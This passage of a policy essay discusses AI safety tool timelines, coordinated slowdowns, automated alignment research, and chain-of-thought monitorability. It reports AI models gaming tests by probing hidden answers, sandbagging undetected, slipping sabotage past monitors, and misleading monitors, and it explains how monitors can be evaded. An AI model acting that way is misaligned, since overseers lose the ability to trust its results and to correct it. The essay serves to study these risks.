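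The present lead looks much shorter than the one or two years Amodei hoped for. IFP estimates that Chinese and open-weight models are around eight months behind the best American ones. In December 2026, Sebastian Raschka calculated that the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best public closed models. American companies have stronger models that they haven't released, so their real lead may be longer. But if AI arrives in 2028, a reliable interpretability scan would be at least 2.3 years late. An eight-month lead would cover less than a third of that delay, and a three-month lead about a ninth.

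Tighter controls could lengthen the lead. Since 19 November, American rules have required licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. The Business Times reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Chinese company Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely. But tighter controls could also make Beijing less willing to sign the deal that Plan A depends on.

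Slowing by agreement wouldn't require anyone to be far ahead. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, a September 2026 ABC News report, describes Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreeing that AI development needs to slow down. The timing of a slowdown matters as much as its size. If companies halve their pace when a dangerous threshold is two years away, they gain two years, but if they wait until it is a month away, they gain only a month. Unfortunately, slowing down early means acting when the evidence of danger is weakest.

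The strongest objections to a slowdown are that it might delay economic growth and new cures, and that anyone outside the agreement could keep going at full speed and catch up. Moving staff and chips into applications, as IFP proposes, would reduce the delay, though not for a cure that only a more capable model could find. Chips and research ideas would also accumulate during the slowdown, so progress could jump when it ended.

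These are good reasons to tie any delay to specific work, but they don't show that continuing without one is safer. IFP also warns that if serious harm comes first, the public may demand a much blunter measure, such as the recently proposed ban on AI data centres.

A planner can tell whether a delay is helping by comparing the tool's expected readiness date before and after the delay. If a company pauses for three months and the readiness date also slips by three months, perhaps because the researchers moved to other work, the company has lost part of its lead and the tool will still be just as late.

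### Speeding the research with AI

AI can already do some safety research faster than people. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 the problem of training a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. The weak model stands for people, and the strong one for a future AI that knows more than its supervisors. They scored each method by how much of the gap between the two models it recovered:

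gap recovered = (result − weak model's score) / (best score − weak model's score)

The "best score" is what the strong model achieves when it learns from correct answers. Two researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and recovered 23% of the gap between the weak model's score and the best score. In five days, the nine copies of Claude recovered 97%, after 800 hours of combined work that cost about $18,000. IFP calls these percentages performance improvements, but they are shares of the gap. If the weak model scored 60 and the best score were 80, the researchers would have reached 64.6 and Claude 79.4.

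Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) says the team chose a problem unusually well suited to automation because it has a single objective score. Claude developed its methods on a task about judging chat replies. The best method also recovered 94% of the gap on mathematics and 47% on coding, but the second-best made coding results worse. When researchers tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, the gain was too small to distinguish from chance. They tested only one idea in a simple way, so a better attempt might succeed.

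Claude also cheated. It worked out some of the hidden test answers by changing one answer at a time and seeing whether the score rose. Wen and colleagues disqualified the cheating they found, but they had not predicted these tricks.

A later experiment, reported in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), covered more problems. AI systems acting as researchers trained small models to reduce ten known faults, such as deception and flattery. Twenty-eight experienced human researchers proposed methods for seven of the faults, and the best AI method beat the best human method on all seven. The AI researchers took about six hours on average to get ahead.

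Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the contest was uneven. The people had up to eight hours to develop an idea and could not revise it after seeing results, while the AI result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Still, the improvements carried over to a test the AIs had never seen and to models up to 4.7 times larger. The team excluded 2.4% of the AI runs for cheating.

In both experiments, a computer could score the results. A computer can also score much of the work on compute verification, such as making cryptographic proofs faster. But it can't score attempts to find an aim that nobody planted, because nobody has the right answers.

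Steps that nobody can hurry limit the gain further. Suppose a tool needs five years of work, 40% of it in steps that must happen one after another at their own pace, such as construction or waiting for official approval. If AI makes the rest ten times faster:

total time = 5 × (0.4 + 0.6/10) = 2.3 years

Even infinitely fast AI couldn't bring the total below two years. If planners could halve the slow share to 20%, perhaps by seeking approval while engineers were still building, the total would fall to 1.4 years. Rearranging the slow steps would therefore save more time than waiting for faster AI.

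The AI that speeds up work on the tool will probably speed up capabilities research too. In this example, if dangerous AI had been four years away, the tool would have been a year late. If AI doubles the pace of capabilities research, the danger arrives in two years and the tool in 2.3, so the tool is about four months late instead of a year.

Using AI to build the tools that check AI is also somewhat circular. A scheming model could sabotage the work, and models that aren't scheming might still mislead people. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at Britain's AI Security Institute make this argument in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*. Much alignment research depends on judgements that people often get wrong, such as what an experiment on one model implies about a more capable one. Training an AI on human approval removes only the mistakes that reviewers notice. Copies of the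 same model also tend to make the same mistakes, so a hundred of their studies that agree may provide little more evidence than one.

Human researchers make mistakes too, and in most sciences later experiments expose them. Bowkis and colleagues fear that in alignment, mistakes might be discovered only after a misaligned model was in use. They see two possible remedies, though neither is ready. Researchers could train AIs on easier tasks and hope that the good judgement carries over, or split hard judgements into parts that people can check.

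Until a late tool is ready, the safest jobs to give AI are those whose results people can check without trusting the AI that produced them. People can test a network tap by attacking it, even if an AI designed it. A computer can check a proof, though someone still has to decide whether the theorem is the right one. There is no comparable check for a conclusion that a new model is safe. Planners should worry if AI-made methods keep improving on familiar tests but stop working on new ones, as the method tried on Claude Sonnet 4 did.

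### Making the plan need less

A planner can also ask for a narrower claim. A company that can't show that a model has no dangerous aim might still show that the model can't do serious damage before someone stops it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes precautions of this kind. OpenAI ran alignment tests that could block internal use, then restricted the model's use for an initial period. Monitoring software alerts people who can halt the model's work.

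Restrictions make a model less useful, and they become less effective as models get better at evading them. They also can't support a full hand-off, which would mean lifting most of them. Better defences outside the company allow more time to finish the tools, because they help society withstand more capable models. IFP argues that the US government would not have needed to restrict Claude Mythos if important computer systems had been secure and their defenders had been able to fix new flaws quickly.

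Developers can also choose designs that are easier to inspect. Today's leading models work through hard problems partly in writing, called a chain of thought. *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) explains that a model can do only a limited amount of computation in one step, so it writes down an intermediate result and reads it back before continuing. People and monitoring software can read these notes. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that monitoring them can be far more effective than monitoring only a model's actions and final answers.

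The notes are not a full record of what the model computes, and they can mislead. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged far fewer of Claude Mythos 5's attacks when it could read the model's claims that nothing was real. But written reasoning is available now, so it is valuable while interpretability is late. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) called it a "new and fragile opportunity" and urged developers to consider how their design decisions would affect it.

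Evidence from 2026 suggests that the ability to monitor models' reasoning is indeed fragile. OpenAI had described its models' reasoning as generally easy to monitor, but in September it found GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning and is less likely to include anything incriminating. When researchers told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on tests without being detected, and it sometimes got sabotage past OpenAI's internal monitors.

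OpenAI found no sign of hidden messages in the reasoning, and the evasion occurred largely in tests that asked for it. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra also received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor. OpenAI counts this as evidence of better alignment, and it may be, but if the monitor relied partly on the written reasoning, the count could also have fallen because that reasoning revealed less.

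Commercial pressure could make this worse. Hashim describes a report in The Information, based on an anonymous source, that Astra uses "recurrent depth", which lets a model do more computation before writing anything down. This can get more performance from a smaller, cheaper model. Greenblatt said that if the report was true, it might be the worst development for AI safety so far. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI did not deny that Astra used the technique, but replied that the depth of its computation was within a factor of two of GPT-4's, which would mean that Astra still had to write down much of its reasoning.

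Developers may be able to keep models' reasoning readable, but it won't necessarily become more readable as models improve. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju, 2026) found that some training makes reasoning easier to monitor, that this effect depends heavily on the data, and that better reasoning performance does not imply more transparency. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) makes monitorability an explicit aim of training. This is promising, provided the model doesn't learn to write reasoning that merely satisfies the monitor.

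A plan can reasonably rely on written reasoning for the current generation of models, but it should include a new measurement of monitorability for each later generation. A second decline like Astra's would be a strong reason to stop relying on written reasoning.

### Choosing a response

The right response depends mainly on why the tool is late.

| Why the tool is late | What to do first |
|---|---|
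| Engineers know how to build it but haven't installed it | Use inspections and chip counts in the meantime |
| It needs a few more months of work | Spend a lead, or agree to slow down |
| It needs years of work that people can check | Use AI labour, and start the slow steps now |
| Nobody knows how to build it | Narrow the claim, restrict the AI, and postpone any decision that can't be reversed |

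Nobody yet knows how to build a test that could show a company that its model has no dangerous hidden aim. Under this rule, a company without such a test would keep people in charge of its research, even after its models were capable of running it.
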